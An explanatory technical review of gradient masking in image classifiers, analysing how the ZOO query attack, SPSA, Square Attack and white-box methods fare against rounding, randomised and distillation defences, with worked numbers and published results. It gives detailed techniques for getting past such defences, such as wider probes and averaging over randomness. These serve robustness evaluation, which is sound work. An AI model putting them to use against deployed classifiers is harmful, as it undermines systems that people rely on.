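Whether gradient masking stops ZOO depends on what it does to the model's scores. Backpropagation calculates the slope of the loss f at a single point, whereas ZOO measures the average slope between two points 2h (0.0002) apart. In an ordinary network the two methods nearly agree, because the loss is almost straight over that distance. A defence that disrupts only the backward pass leaves f unchanged and has no effect on ZOO, but one that makes f flat, jagged or noisy over 0.0002 affects it, even if f still has a slope over a wider distance. The attack can also cause flatness itself, as Chen and colleagues found on MNIST, where their tanh substitution shrank the probes until the estimates vanished.

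The worked examples that follow use invented numbers to show the size of each effect.

### Broken backpropagation

Suppose a defence uses a separate program to invert each image, turning x into 1 − x, before the network classifies it. A white-box attacker's software gets no gradient because it cannot backpropagate through that program. If the loss has a slope of 0.45 with respect to the network's input, which is typical for CIFAR-10, its slope with respect to the attacker's pixel is −0.45. Starting from a loss of 10, ZOO measures 9.999955 after raising the pixel by 0.0001 and 10.000045 after lowering it by the same amount. Its estimate is −0.00009 / 0.0002 = −0.45, which rounding in 32-bit arithmetic shifts by only about 0.005. ZOO needs no more queries than it would against an undefended model.

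Numerical errors in the backward pass also don't affect ZOO. Athalye and colleagues found one in stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly sets some neurons' outputs to zero. Backpropagation through it divided by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode until the team fixed the calculation. ZOO never performs that division, although the defence's randomness would still affect its estimates.

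Vanishing gradients are harder to classify. When a long chain of operations has a slope close to zero, ZOO's estimate is also close to zero because the function is flat at that point. ZOO can do better than backpropagation only if the function is flat locally but its output changes over a longer distance.

PixelDefend, which rebuilds each image before classifying it, seems to be flat only locally. Uesato and colleagues attacked the complete system with SPSA, the method that probes every pixel at once in random directions. They reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10% while changing each value by at most 8 grey levels. The attack used 8,192 slope estimates per step for up to 100 steps. This could take 1.6 million queries per image, so they tested only 100 images.

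This result shows that the scores can still guide an attack when backpropagation is impractical, but ZOO might still fail with its usual settings. SPSA's probing step was 0.01, apparently on the scale from 0 to 1, which is 100 times ZOO's step of 0.0001. Uesato and colleagues also used a version of PixelDefend that adjusts pixels continuously. The original sets each pixel to a whole grey level, so a change of 0.0001 might not affect its output.

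Such defences preserve slopes over longer distances because a step that cleans up images has to return something close to its input, or the classifier would fail on ordinary pictures. If the attacker moves the input far enough, the step's output has to move too, whatever the derivative at any one point. Athalye and colleagues rely on the same property in their white-box attacks. When they calculate gradients, they treat the clean-up step as if it returned its input unchanged.

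### Scores that round to zero

Suppose the target class's logit is 10 below the leading class's. Its score is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045, which is large enough for ZOO to use. Defensive distillation at T = 100 multiplies every logit by roughly 100, so the gap becomes 1,000 and the score becomes e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵. The computer stores this as zero because it is below the smallest positive number in both 32-bit arithmetic (about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵) and 64-bit arithmetic (about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴).

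Chen and colleagues define the logarithm of zero as minus infinity, which makes the targeted loss infinite at both probes. In computer arithmetic, infinity minus infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). If the software followed the published formulas literally, NaN would enter ADAM's running averages and then the pixel, corrupting every later query.

Adding a small constant to each score, as Liu and colleagues do, makes the loss finite but leaves it flat. With a constant of 10⁻³⁰, for example, the loss is 69.1 at both probes, so the estimate is exactly zero. Untargeted attacks have the same problem if every rival class scores zero, but they can proceed if at least one rival class has a usable score.

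The logarithm in ZOO's loss gives it some protection. In 32-bit arithmetic, a losing class's score keeps its full precision until the gap between the logits reaches about 87, and it becomes zero at about 103. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's score. Once the correct class's logit leads by about 17, that score rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy to 0. An attacker who estimated slopes from the cross-entropy would get zero beyond that point, whereas ZOO's loss works for gaps about five times as large.

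Distilled networks are probably within ZOO's limit in some cases and beyond it in others. At T = 100, Carlini and Wagner measured logits with an average absolute value of about 48 per class. Two logits of that size with opposite signs are about 96 apart, close to the point where the score disappears. ZOO's chance of success would then depend on the image and the target.

Liu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that ZOO was not designed for distilled networks. They presented their own black-box method as, to their knowledge, the first attempt to attack a distilled network using only its output scores. They also described a workaround in which an attacker with access to a version of the network distilled at a low temperature makes adversarial examples on it and transfers them to the high-temperature version.

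### Ballot-reading networks

Scores can also saturate in networks that have no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained six classifiers to judge whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned US ballot. They considered an attack in which a compromised printing company prints bubbles that look empty to voters but that the counting machine reads as marked. They assumed a white-box attacker because voluntary federal guidelines require vendors to publish how their machines classify marks.

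They first attacked three of the classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps while limiting the total change to the image. The test used 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, each an image of 40 × 50 grey pixels. For a ResNet-20 network trained only on clearly filled or clearly empty bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. A smaller convolutional network gave zero gradients for all the filled bubbles but none of the empty ones, and a linear classifier gave no zero gradients for any image.

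To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues worked through the last layer by hand for two similar-looking marks. The first had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and its computed scores were exactly 1 and 0. The cross-entropy gradient starts with the difference between the scores and the correct answer, which was also 1 and 0, so the gradient was zero from the last layer back to the pixels. The second mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1. The lower of its two scores was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and its gradient was not zero.

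They attribute the zero to the limits of 32-bit arithmetic. The first mark's losing score should be about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, which is still above the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. But numbers this small have few significant digits, and software for graphics processors often rounds them to zero.

ZOO would have trouble with the first mark. If the score becomes zero, the loss is infinite. If the computer keeps the nonzero score, it can change only in steps of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so its logarithm changes in steps of about 0.004. If the slope is below about 20, both probes would usually have the same loss. The second mark has a finite loss of 36.6 with full precision, so ZOO should work normally there.

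Mahmood and colleagues fixed the white-box attack by replacing the cross-entropy with a loss based on logits. They started from the difference of logits ratio, which divides the margin between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. A ballot classifier has only two classes, so they dropped the denominator and kept the margin, which is essentially Carlini and Wagner's loss.

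The table gives ResNet-20's accuracy under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The budget is the largest allowed change to any pixel.

| Training images and attack loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles, logit margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear and ambiguous marks, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
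| Clear and ambiguous marks, logit margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole image, so 100% accuracy at that budget must mean that the attack failed. With the logit margin, the network trained on both clear bubbles and ambiguous marks had no resistance even at the smallest budget. The network trained only on clear bubbles was hard to fool with small changes, although it correctly classified only 78.6% of a validation set that included ambiguous marks. Both networks had produced zero gradients, so zero gradients did not indicate how close the adversarial examples were.

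An attacker who sees only scores can't copy this repair once rounding has turned a score into zero. IBM's released code offers the logit-based loss only for the white-box attack. If the model instead returns log-scores that it calculates directly from the logits, ZOO could use them, because even a log-score of −1,000 is an ordinary number that doesn't round to zero.

Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to observe gradient masking in classifiers without a defence. But *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* had already reported accidental masking in 2021, in networks trained to protect the privacy of their training data. This training limits the size of each gradient and adds noise to it. With some settings, PGD's success rate on one of the two architectures tested levelled off below 100% after about ten steps. The training isn't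 designed to make networks robust, so Mahmood and colleagues' claim holds only if it still counts as a defence.

### Inputs rounded to steps

A model that rounds its input to whole grey levels affects ZOO in the same way as ordinary image files. One level (0.0039) is much larger than the probing step, so if the attack starts from an unaltered image, every estimate of the margin's slope is zero. The slope of the squared distance is also zero there, because the image has not changed yet. ADAM and Newton therefore both take steps of size zero, and the attack stops after 100 iterations without progress.

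If the attacker first adds a little random noise, so that pixels lie between two grey levels, the two probes fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold with probability 0.0002 / 0.0039, or about 5%. When they do, the loss changes by a whole grey level's worth, and the estimate is about 20 times too large. The other 95% of estimates are zero. The average is correct, but the attacker needs about 20 pairs of queries for each nonzero estimate. Increasing h to one grey level avoids this because every pair then compares two different images.

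Coarser rounding requires wider probes. Thermometer encoding with ten levels has thresholds 0.1 apart. For a pixel at 0.66, probes at 0.6599 and 0.6601 produce the same code, 1111110000. With h = 0.05, the probes are at 0.61 and 0.71, and the upper one produces 1111111000.

A wide probe can also measure changes that the attacker isn't allowed to make. With a perturbation budget of 0.031, the pixel at 0.66 can reach only 0.691, so its code can't change. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 62% of them are close enough to a threshold to cross it. Setting h equal to the budget would show which ones. Encoding therefore removes some of the attacker's options, but too few to protect the network. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a thermometer-encoded network to 0% within this budget by replacing the steps with ramps in the backward pass.

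JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, expresses each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. At a quality setting of 75, the smallest standard rounding step for brightness is 5. Changing one pixel by one grey level moves each strength by at most 0.25, so rounding usually removes the change. Changing all 64 pixels by 2.55 grey levels, each up or down at random, typically moves each strength by about 2.55, which is enough to alter many of the rounded values.

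This helps explain why SPSA, whose step of 0.01 is 2.55 grey levels, worked against a JPEG defence at the same quality setting. Uesato and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with changes of at most 2 grey levels, whereas examples transferred from the undefended model had left accuracy at 15%. ZOO would have to change single pixels by much more, or change whole blocks together, for the effect to survive the compression.

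Some hardware rounds inputs even when no one intends it as a defence. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the deep-learning library PyTorch by default lets convolutions on NVIDIA processors use TensorFloat-32, a fast format with only 10 bits for the digits of each number. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 0.0005 apart. If pixel values go straight into the first convolution, ZOO's two probes of a bright pixel would round to the same number about 59% of the time. When they round to different numbers, the estimate would be about 2.4 times too large.

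ZOO implementations don't always use the published probing step. Holistic AI's version sets "variable_h", which appears to be this step, to 0.2 by default. That is 2,000 times the value in the original paper and equal to 51 grey levels, so its probes would easily cross the thresholds of an 8-bit image or a ten-level thermometer code. A ZOO result against a rounding defence is therefore hard to interpret without the value of h.

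### Random scores

If a model resizes the image at random or switches off random neurons, the same query can return different scores each time. Suppose this adds independent noise with standard deviation s to each loss. The difference between two losses then has a standard deviation of 1.41s, and dividing by 2h gives the error in the slope:

error = 1.41s / 2h = s / 1.41h

With s = 0.01, the error is 71 at h = 0.0001 but 0.07 at h = 0.1. If the true slope is 2, a single estimate at h = 0.0001 has the right sign only 51% of the time.

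Averaging n estimates divides the error by √n. The table shows how many pairs of queries the attacker needs to reduce the error to half the slope, at which point the averaged estimate has the right sign about 98% of the time.

| True slope | Pairs at h = 0.0001 | Pairs at h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 0.45 (typical for CIFAR-10) | 99,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 (typical for Inception-v3) | 200 million | 200 |

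Even for a slope of 2, one full gradient of an MNIST image at the smaller step would take 7.8 million queries. A wider probe needs far fewer, but it measures the average slope over a fifth of the pixel's range, which may differ from the slope at the image. The best step grows with the cube root of the noise, and this rule supports a similar choice. For a loss of 12, noise of 0.01 raises the scale of the best step from 0.005 to about 0.09.

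ADAM's running averages reduce the problem slightly. In a full MNIST run, each pixel receives about 490 updates. If the pixel's slope stayed at 2, these updates would move it by about 0.14 in the right direction and by about 0.22 at random, ignoring the distance term and the limits of the pixel range. Over 784 pixels, the random movement alone gives an L2 distance of about 6, compared with ZOO-ADAM's usual 1.5 to 2. The attack might still change the label, but it would cover the image in visible noise.

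ZOO-Newton would do much worse because its curvature estimate divides noise by h², so the same noise of 0.01 produces a curvature error of about 2.4 million. About half of the estimates would be large and positive, which makes the step almost zero. The other half would be negative, so ZOO-Newton would use the plain slope and move the pixel by about 0.01 × 71 = 0.7, most of its range, in an almost random direction.

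White-box attackers need far less averaging, because they don't divide by h. They get the exact gradient for each random draw, so they only have to average out the variation between draws. Athalye and colleagues found that averaging ten gradients per step was enough against stochastic activation pruning. An attacker who runs a copy of the model and controls its random numbers could give ZOO part of this advantage by using the same draw for both probes. The noise would then cancel, and the attacker would only have to average over different draws.

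Randomness also changes what counts as an adversarial example, since an image may fool the model on one query and not on the next. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a wrong answer ten times out of ten. Even under this strict test, accuracy with activation pruning fell below 10% at a budget of 0.031, so nearly every image had a nearby version that reliably fooled the model.

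### Slopes that mislead

A slope that is easy to measure can still point the attacker the wrong way. This can happen after adversarial training with a single-step attack, if the network learns only to make that one step harmless. According to Uesato and colleagues, Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated in 2017 that such training masks gradients unless the training attack starts from a randomly altered image.

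Suppose a pixel's original value gives a loss of 5, and the loss has a slope of +20 within 0.01 of that value and −10 everywhere else. The attacker should brighten the pixel, because the loss falls steadily after a small initial rise to 5.2. ZOO measures +20, which is correct at the original value, and darkens the pixel instead. The pixel settles 0.01 below its original value, where the loss is 4.8 and rises in both directions. A white-box attack that takes small steps would end up in the same place.

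A wider probe gives a different answer:

| Probing step h | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | +20 |
| 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −4 |
| 0.1 | −7 |

Once h exceeds 0.03, the two probes mostly measure the long slope outside the misleading region, so the estimated gradient has the right sign. Uesato and colleagues similarly expected that SPSA might find better solutions than exact gradients where the loss oscillates rapidly. ZOO gets almost none of this benefit at h = 0.0001.

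An attacker can also escape the trap by starting from a random point. If the pixel starts more than 0.01 above its original value, the local slope is −10, and following it keeps lowering the loss. If the pixel starts below that point, the slope leads back to the trap, so the attacker may need several attempts. Uesato and colleagues start their attacks at random points for this reason. ZOO starts from the unmodified image, where single-step training has its strongest effect.

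On real images, the misleading region extends in thousands of directions, and changing one pixel value is a poor way to sample outside it. Changing a single CIFAR-10 value by 0.1 moves the image an L2 distance of 0.1. SPSA changes all 3,072 values by only 0.01 each, which moves the image 0.55.

Single-step training doesn't always produce a trap of this kind. The network that Gomes described resisted single-step attacks but not an attack that followed its gradients in smaller steps, because the gradients were misleading only over a large step. ZOO also takes many small steps and re-estimates the gradient as it goes, so it would probably have succeeded.

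Training on multi-step attacks seems to avoid the problem. Uesato and colleagues attacked such a network with PGD and SPSA, using a budget of 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of all images. They call this evidence "far from conclusive", but if exact gradients had been widely misleading, SPSA's wider probes should have found many more adversarial examples.

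### Effects on ZOO and ways around them

The table below assumes ZOO's published settings, with h = 0.0001 and a start from the unaltered image.

| Kind of masking | Effect on ZOO as published | What still gets through | Do adversarial examples remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only backpropagation is broken | None | ZOO itself | Yes, all of them, because the function is unchanged |
| Scores round to zero | The loss is infinite or constant, so there is no usable slope | White-box attacks on logits, transfer attacks, and ZOO if the model returns log-scores | Yes, because rescaling the logits leaves the labels unchanged |
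| Inputs round to steps | Every estimate is zero | Probes at least as wide as the rounding step, and random-direction probes | Usually, although some small changes no longer have any effect |
| Scores are random | Noise swamps the estimates, especially for ZOO-Newton | Wider probes and averaging | Usually, but they have to work for most random draws |
| The local slope misleads | ZOO measures it correctly and may get stuck | Random starts, wider probes and transfer attacks | Yes, if training changed the slopes without moving the class boundary |

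## Experiments on masked models and how masking is detected

Few researchers have tested ZOO itself on a masked model. Most of the evidence comes from other query attacks, which either probe the model with larger input changes than ZOO uses or search without estimating gradients.

### ZOO against rounding and compression

*GenAttack* (2018) provides the most direct test. It introduces a genetic algorithm for making adversarial examples and compares it with ZOO against three defences. Both attacks tried to make ImageNet classifiers output a randomly chosen label. Two of the defences, bit-depth reduction (which rounds pixel values to fewer levels) and JPEG compression at quality 75, cannot be differentiated. The third, ensemble adversarial training, trains a network partly on adversarial examples made on other networks.

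| Defence | ZOO's success | GenAttack's success | GenAttack's median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 100% | 11,081 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 6% | 95% | 21,966 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 8% | 95% | 16,301 |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 23,822 |

ZOO's failures on the two rounding defences are expected, given its tiny probing step. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because ZOO succeeded on only 18% of photographs even without a defence, so JPEG compression can't have lowered its success rate by more than 18 percentage points. In Tu and colleagues' targeted test on ImageNet, ZOO had succeeded on 76%.

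GenAttack starts with a few random images within the perturbation budget. In each round it keeps the image with the best loss and builds the others by mixing pixels from promising images and adding noise. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05, this noise initially reaches 0.02 per value, or 200 times ZOO's probing step, and much of it therefore remains after rounding. The JPEG test used a larger budget of 0.15, or 38 grey levels, which allows quite visible changes.

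The algorithm also worked against a randomised defence, total variance minimisation, which drops half of an image's pixels at random and rebuilds the picture from the rest. It averaged the loss over 32 queries for each candidate image and succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, again with a budget of 0.15. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the target label three times in a row. The median number of queries was about 188,000. When the classifier was not retrained, the defence reduced its accuracy on ordinary images from 80% to 40%.

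*GenAttack* overstates the limits of attacks based on estimated gradients when it concludes that they "cannot be directly applied" to non-differentiable defences. SPSA estimates gradients, and with a probing step of 0.01 it reduced accuracy to zero behind the same kind of JPEG compression.

### Measuring what an attack misses

Uesato and colleagues, who ran that SPSA test, proposed a measure of how far an attack can understate a model's weakness. A model's adversarial risk is its average loss when an attacker replaces each test image with the worst image within the perturbation budget. Nobody can search all those images, so researchers report the loss on the images that some particular attack finds. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

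Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

where θ stands for the model's weights, f for the attack, L for the true adversarial risk and L̂ for the measured one. Suppose one attack leaves a model with 75% accuracy and a stronger attack leaves it with none. The model's obscurity to the first attack is then 75 percentage points. In general, a stronger attack gives only a lower bound, because a still stronger one might find more.

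Obscurity depends on the attack as well as the model. For example, a network behind JPEG compression may be highly obscure to ZOO with its published settings but hardly obscure to SPSA.

Uesato and colleagues tested each defence much as its designers had, then tried an attack they expected to work better. The perturbation budgets were 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the first test | Stronger attack | Accuracy left |
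|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | SPSA | At most 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | PGD through the whole system | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | Gradient descent over random patterns | At most 1% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | SPSA | 51%, so no improvement |

Query attacks broke only the first two defences. The guided denoiser, which cleans each image with a neural network before classifying it, had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks made without knowledge of which defence they would be tested on. Its designers' white-box test used adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier, which hardly affected the defended one. But the denoiser is differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier as a single network.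 The denoiser does not mask the gradients, and ZOO should be able to estimate them as well as on any other network.

In the original test of random resizing, the attack targeted 21 fixed combinations of size and padding at once. An image can fool the model under those 21 combinations but fail under others, so Uesato and colleagues drew a new combination for each gradient step.

Uesato and colleagues compared SPSA with ZOO-ADAM only on undefended networks, and considered the choice of gradient-free optimiser relatively unimportant. ZOO's result on JPEG suggests that the optimiser, or at least its probing step, matters a lot against rounding defences.

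### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team used three methods of recovering useful gradients to break six of the seven completely and the other partly.

If one layer has no useful derivative, the attacker runs the real layer in the forward pass but replaces it with a similar, differentiable function when backpropagating. The resulting gradients are approximate, so the attack may need more iterations. The forward pass has to use the real layer, because using the substitute in both passes was ineffective against PixelDefend and much less effective against thermometer encoding.

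**Averaging over randomness.** The attacker follows the average gradient over several random draws, as in the attacks on random resizing and stochastic activation pruning.

Some defences run a long calculation g that moves each image towards the nearest typical one. An attacker can avoid backpropagating through g by using a change of variables, writing the image as x = h(z) and choosing h so that g leaves every h(z) unchanged. The attacker then searches over z.

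Defense-GAN, the defence that was only partly broken, replaces each MNIST digit with the nearest digit that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that the generator could produce, which a perfect search for the nearest digit would have left unchanged. The actual search is imperfect and often changed them enough to spoil the attack. An attack using a differentiable stand-in for the defence succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy.

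The first repair requires some knowledge of the defence, which a ZOO attacker usually lacks. Wider probes are the nearest black-box equivalent.

### Adversarial training as the contrast

Adversarial training on examples made with multi-step PGD withstood the attacks in both the Athalye and Uesato studies, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 8 grey levels. Uesato and colleagues found that PGD and SPSA reached similar final losses on almost every image. The other ICLR defence without obfuscated gradients, cascade adversarial training, kept about 15% accuracy when pixels could change by half as much.

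Later defences have improved on the 47% figure. In tests by Gomes, the best of a group of published defences, a 2020 network, kept 61.5% accuracy under a much stronger combination of attacks. Athalye and colleagues reported that adversarial training was difficult to apply to ImageNet at the time, and that training against L∞ changes gave only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

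Masking can also weaken adversarial training, which depends on finding the network's adversarial examples efficiently. A network with thermometer encoding was trained on examples from an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, and its reported accuracy under that same attack was 80%. Using a different attack, Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

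### Where query attacks fail

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 models. The table gives the accuracy of six CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The white-box attack is the basic iterative method, which is closely related to PGD, adapted to use approximate or averaged gradients where necessary. The query attacks could use up to 20,000 queries per image.

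| Network | No attack | White-box | NES | SPSA | 𝒩ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 94.1% | 12.2% | 12.1% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 48.6% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | 84.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 64.9% | 55.8% |

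JPEG compression gave almost no protection. Random self-ensemble, which adds noise inside the network and averages several predictions, stopped NES and SPSA almost completely. Half of the images needed a change of 0.293 or more per value before NES could fool the network, compared with 0.018 for the white-box attack. So there were still adversarial examples close to the original images, but the noise kept NES from finding them. Dong and colleagues give the same explanation, that random predictions make the estimated gradients useless.

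Even this protection depended on the attack. 𝒩ATTACK, which learns a probability distribution whose samples are likely to fool the model, reduced accuracy to 48.6% within the same query limit. On ImageNet, too, the two random defences in the benchmark were generally the most robust against query attacks. Dong and colleagues also ran ZOO, but it minimises L2 distance, so it does not appear in this L∞ comparison.

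A query attack can also fail because it uses too few queries. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) describes SPSA attacks on scanned documents with a budget of 0.10. Under attack, one type of network had 2.5% accuracy without a defence and 79.1% with JPEG compression. A second type had 39.7% without a defence and 47.9% with compression.

JPEG compression may look like a strong defence for the first network only because the attack was weak. It used 40 random perturbations per step for 20 steps, or about 1,600 queries per image if each perturbation takes two. Uesato and colleagues allowed up to 1.6 million queries when they broke JPEG compression. The attack on documents also failed to fool the second network reliably, even without a defence.

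Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021), in *Beware the Black-Box*, did not test query attacks, reasoning that masking can neutralise score-based attacks and that even a little noise may deter query attacks of any kind. Instead, they trained substitute models on some or all of the target's original training images, labelled by the defended model, and used them to generate transfer attacks. Seven of nine recent defences improved security against these attacks by less than 25% compared with an undefended network. An attacker who cannot use ZOO because of masking may therefore still succeed with a transfer attack, given enough training data.

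### Square Attack on masked networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested their random-search attack on networks against which PGD was known to perform poorly. One was an MNIST network that was adversarially trained against L∞ changes and masks its gradients under L2 changes. The table gives its accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.5.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD, one random start | 69.2% |
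| PGD, 100 random starts | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | 94.9% |
| SimBA | 75.8% |
| Bandit attack | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% |

The four query attacks each had 10,000 queries per image, and their success ranged from almost none to almost total. SignHunter failed mostly because of how it searches, rather than because of masking. It considers only perturbations that change every pixel by the same amount, up or down, which are a small part of what an L2 budget allows.

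Square Attack also did well against models trained with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, one run of PGD left 70.6% accuracy. PGD with 10,000 random starts left 5.0%, and a single run of Square Attack left 2.6% within 20,000 queries. The bandit attack, which estimates gradients, left 37.3%. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack left 7.2%, compared with 1.7% for PGD with 100 starts and 27.0% for PGD with one.

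The advantage was smaller where the gradients were useful. On an adversarially trained MNIST network under L∞ changes, Square Attack left 88.25% accuracy, compared with 88.13% for the best previous attack. It needed 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each to reach that result.

### Query attacks as a test for masking

Researchers can detect masking by comparing black-box attacks with white-box attacks such as PGD. A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and run a query attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one. If a black-box attack finds more adversarial examples than PGD does, PGD has missed some, often because the gradients are masked.

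Thermometer encoding showed a sign of gradient masking before anyone had broken it. Its accuracy was 80% under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients, including this one:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative attacks.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
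3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

The ballot-reading network that kept 100% accuracy at a budget of 255/255 showed both the third sign and the fifth.

Each sign shows that an attack performed badly, which can happen without masking, for example when the step size is poorly chosen. Small differences may also be due to chance. In Dong and colleagues' benchmark, TRADES was one percentage point less accurate under 𝒩ATTACK than under the white-box attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a 2025 paper which found that TRADES masks gradients under some training settings, but a one-point difference isn't enough to show that it did so here.

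The absence of a sign of masking is harder to interpret than its presence. Random self-ensemble passes the second test because the adapted white-box attack did far better than the query attacks, NES and SPSA, but only because the noise had disabled those query attacks. Gomes gives examples that involve no deliberate randomness. These figures are all for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. AutoAttack, in the last column, combines four attacks.

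| Training method | One-step attack | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial training | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

Gomes judged that all four networks masked their gradients, yet SPSA never clearly beat PGD. In the first network, only the one-step attack failed, which is the reverse of the first warning sign. Gomes therefore proposed a large gap between a reasonable one-step attack and stronger ones as another sign. Other signs revealed masking in Adversarial Interpolation. Doubling PGD's budget reduced accuracy only from 73.5% to 70.0%, and accuracy was still 4% with no limit on the budget.

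### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks to reduce the risk of relying on one unsuitable attack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using the difference of logits ratio, which avoids the saturated softmax. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients, so it may succeed where the other three fail.

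According to Talluri, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack did better than the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models in that study.

Testing with a fixed set of attacks can still overestimate robustness. Talluri cites a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Margin Decomposition targets a kind of masking in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest, which leads attacks in a poor direction.

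### A defence that passes the checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case, but some later researchers claimed that a defence did not rely on masking if it showed none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) provide a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

Popovic and colleagues use the example of parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns during training how much to add. The paper that introduced it had reported none of the five signs. The team used adversarial training on networks with and without the noise, then attacked each network with ten steps of PGD from five random starts. They also tested the noisy networks by averaging the gradient over 25 random draws for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S, a transformer.

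| Network and budget | No noise | Noise, one draw per step | Noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise seemed to make every network more robust, but when the attacker averaged it out, accuracy fell below that of the network without noise. The same happened with the other noise placements tested. This may be because the noise weakened the attack used in training, as thermometer encoding did, so the networks learned from easier examples.

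Popovic and colleagues' counterexample relies on the original paper for the claim that the defence passes the checklist, and they do not report repeating the five checks on their own ImageNet networks. Anyone testing a randomised defence should still follow their advice to include an attack that averages over the randomness, though they add that even this may not reveal every case of masking.

### Recent defences

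In August 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier that takes an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of a network. Within months, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues reported that its randomness and method of combining predictions masked the gradients, and that adaptive attacks removed most of its apparent robustness. Fort replied that an error in their code had let perturbations exceed the allowed size, and that the defence kept some robustness when the limit was enforced.

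Purification with diffusion models adds noise to an image and then gradually removes it. It combines the long calculations of PixelDefend with the use of noise found in random defences. According to Talluri, a 2025 study found that earlier tests had computed the gradients incorrectly and used too few random samples. The robustness collapsed when both problems were fixed.

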